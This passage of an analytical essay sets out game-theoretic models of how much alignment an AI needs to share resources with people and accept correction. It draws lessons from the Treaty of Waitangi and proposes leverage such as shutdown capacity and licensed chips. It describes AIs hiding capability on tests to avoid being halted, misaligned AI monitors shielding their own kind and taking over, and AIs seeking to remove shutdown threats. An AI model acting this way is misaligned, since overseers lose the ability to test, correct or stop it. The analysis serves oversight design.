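When s stays at 5, people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving them that fifth, so it has to care about them more to do so. Bargaining power makes little difference at high capability. At κ = 100, for example, people would need an alignment of at least 0.97 under any method of dividing the resources.

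If s grows as fast as κ, people need an ever smaller share, and moderate alignment is enough. Cheapness does help in this case, at least until people's needs for land, food and energy stop shrinking. The values of α depend on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs, so we can't use 0.98 as a threshold for judging a real AI.

The result also assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources would always help achieve it, as with making as many paperclips as possible. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips would soon have little use for more land, so even slight concern for people might lead it to leave them plenty. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. But even an AI with a modest goal might collect extra resources to guard against interference.

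Making AI's goals satiable would not be enough if people also wanted to be able to correct it. An AI that accepts correction gives up part of its goal, and it gives up more if human oversight works well. In one case of Mohseni's model, people care equally about control and consumption, and the AI has all the bargaining power. The AI might then need an alignment of up to 0.17 to accept oversight that would correct it 10 percent of the time, and up to 0.5 if oversight would correct it 50 percent of the time.

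An AI might also have learned to care about something that only resembles human well-being, such as how satisfied people say they are. It would then be less aligned than it appears.

Alignment also has to last. If AIs that keep more resources make more copies of themselves, those that share with people will multiply more slowly than those that don't. Suppose that aligned AIs leave people 20 percent of their resources. To stop selfish AIs from spreading, monitors must take away at least 20 percent of the selfish AIs' resources on average. Monitors who catch half of them and confiscate 30 percent of what each one caught has will take only 15 percent on average, so the selfish AIs will spread. If people needed only 1 percent, the same monitors would be more than sufficient.

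Using AIs as monitors is riskier, because misaligned monitors might not report others like themselves. If honest AI monitors caught half of the selfish AIs and confiscated 80 percent, they could keep a few selfish AIs from spreading. But once selfish AIs made up more than half of the population, and therefore more than half of the monitors, they would take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch.

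### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

In 1840 New Zealand had about 70,000 Māori and 2,000 permanent European settlers, according to NZHistory's *NZ in the 19th century*. That year Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori possession of their land. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori and wanted more land. War broke out in 1860, and the government later confiscated more than a million hectares from Māori.

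The treaty eventually brought some compensation. Te Tai's *What are Treaty settlements and why are they needed?* counts 86 settlements by January 2023 and values all completed settlements at NZ$2.6 billion. That is about 2 percent of the New Zealand government's annual spending.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to keep today's terms but will have less reason to keep them later. The weaker party can foresee this and may decide to fight, or otherwise stop the change, while it still can.

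For example, suppose that people and an AI now share 100 units of output, with 40 going to people. If AI development continues, output will rise to 1,000, and people could then have 100 and the AI 900. But by then the AI will be strong enough to offer people only 10. If people expect this, they will halt development and keep their 40. The AI will stay at 60, and both will be much worse off than if they had split the 1,000 that way.

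In Mohseni's version of this problem, if an AI could bind itself to giving people a future share, they would have no reason for a halt that hurt both sides. Enough alignment would also solve the problem, because people could trust the AI without a binding promise. But moderate alignment can make the problem worse. In one of his examples, it gives people a better deal today, so they have more to lose and halt development more often.

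Nobody knows how to write a contract that a much more intelligent party could not escape. People could ask for something in advance, such as ownership of power stations or mines, but they would still need someone to protect it. They would get better terms while they could still credibly threaten to stop cooperating, because the AI would have more bargaining power later.

People would also need to know when to stop. If they plan to halt any AI that becomes too capable, even a well-aligned AI may have a reason to deliberately do badly on tests. In Mohseni's model, an AI hides its ability whenever it loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain from continuing. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests expose 90 percent of those that hide, it will hide whenever it loses less than 10 by doing so. Tests would then reveal little about capability, and hiding it would not prove that an AI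 was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

His model treats humanity as one party that can decide to stop, but if one country halted development, its rivals might continue, and companies would have a strong incentive to move elsewhere. Similarly, individual chiefs in New Zealand wanted trade with Europeans, so they had reasons to welcome settlers even if Māori as a whole would have been safer with fewer of them.

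### Keeping some leverage on purpose

People could try to keep AI dependent on them. A government might, for example, require human technicians in chip factories or forbid AI companies from automating the repair of power lines. Such rules would slow growth, and companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

A legal requirement is also a weak form of dependence. If robots could repair the lines and only the law stopped them, a strike would give the technicians leverage only until somebody changed or broke the law. The Northern Territory's cattle companies needed Aboriginal stockmen for decades, but once labor became more expensive, they spent their money on fences and helicopters instead. An AI that had to employ people would have the same incentive to prepare to do without them.

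Mohseni also recommends preserving people's ability to inflict losses on AI. People might keep the means to cut power to data centers, or hold reserves of food and equipment so that they could survive a shutdown. The threat would have to grow with the AI's output, and the AI would have a reason to remove it. Anyone who could shut down the data centers could also threaten hospitals and banks that depended on them, and a hostile country could try to steal the means to do so.

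Both approaches work better as a delay than as permanent protection. A few years of slower growth could be well worth accepting if people used the time to learn how to check an AI's goals or make them satiable. Otherwise, they would face the same decision later with less leverage.

Engineers could combine the two approaches in chips that stop working unless an outside authority regularly renews their license. An AI that could not make its own chips would then depend on whoever issued the license.

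If a single government held the keys, it would gain enormous power over everyone else. Ten governments could share them, but much would depend on how many had to agree to renew a license. If any one of the ten could renew it, a misaligned AI would need to win over only one. If all ten had to agree, each could threaten to shut down the world's computers to get its way. If seven had to agree, any four could stop an AI by refusing, but no single government could do so alone. Citizens would still need some way to make their government join in refusing.
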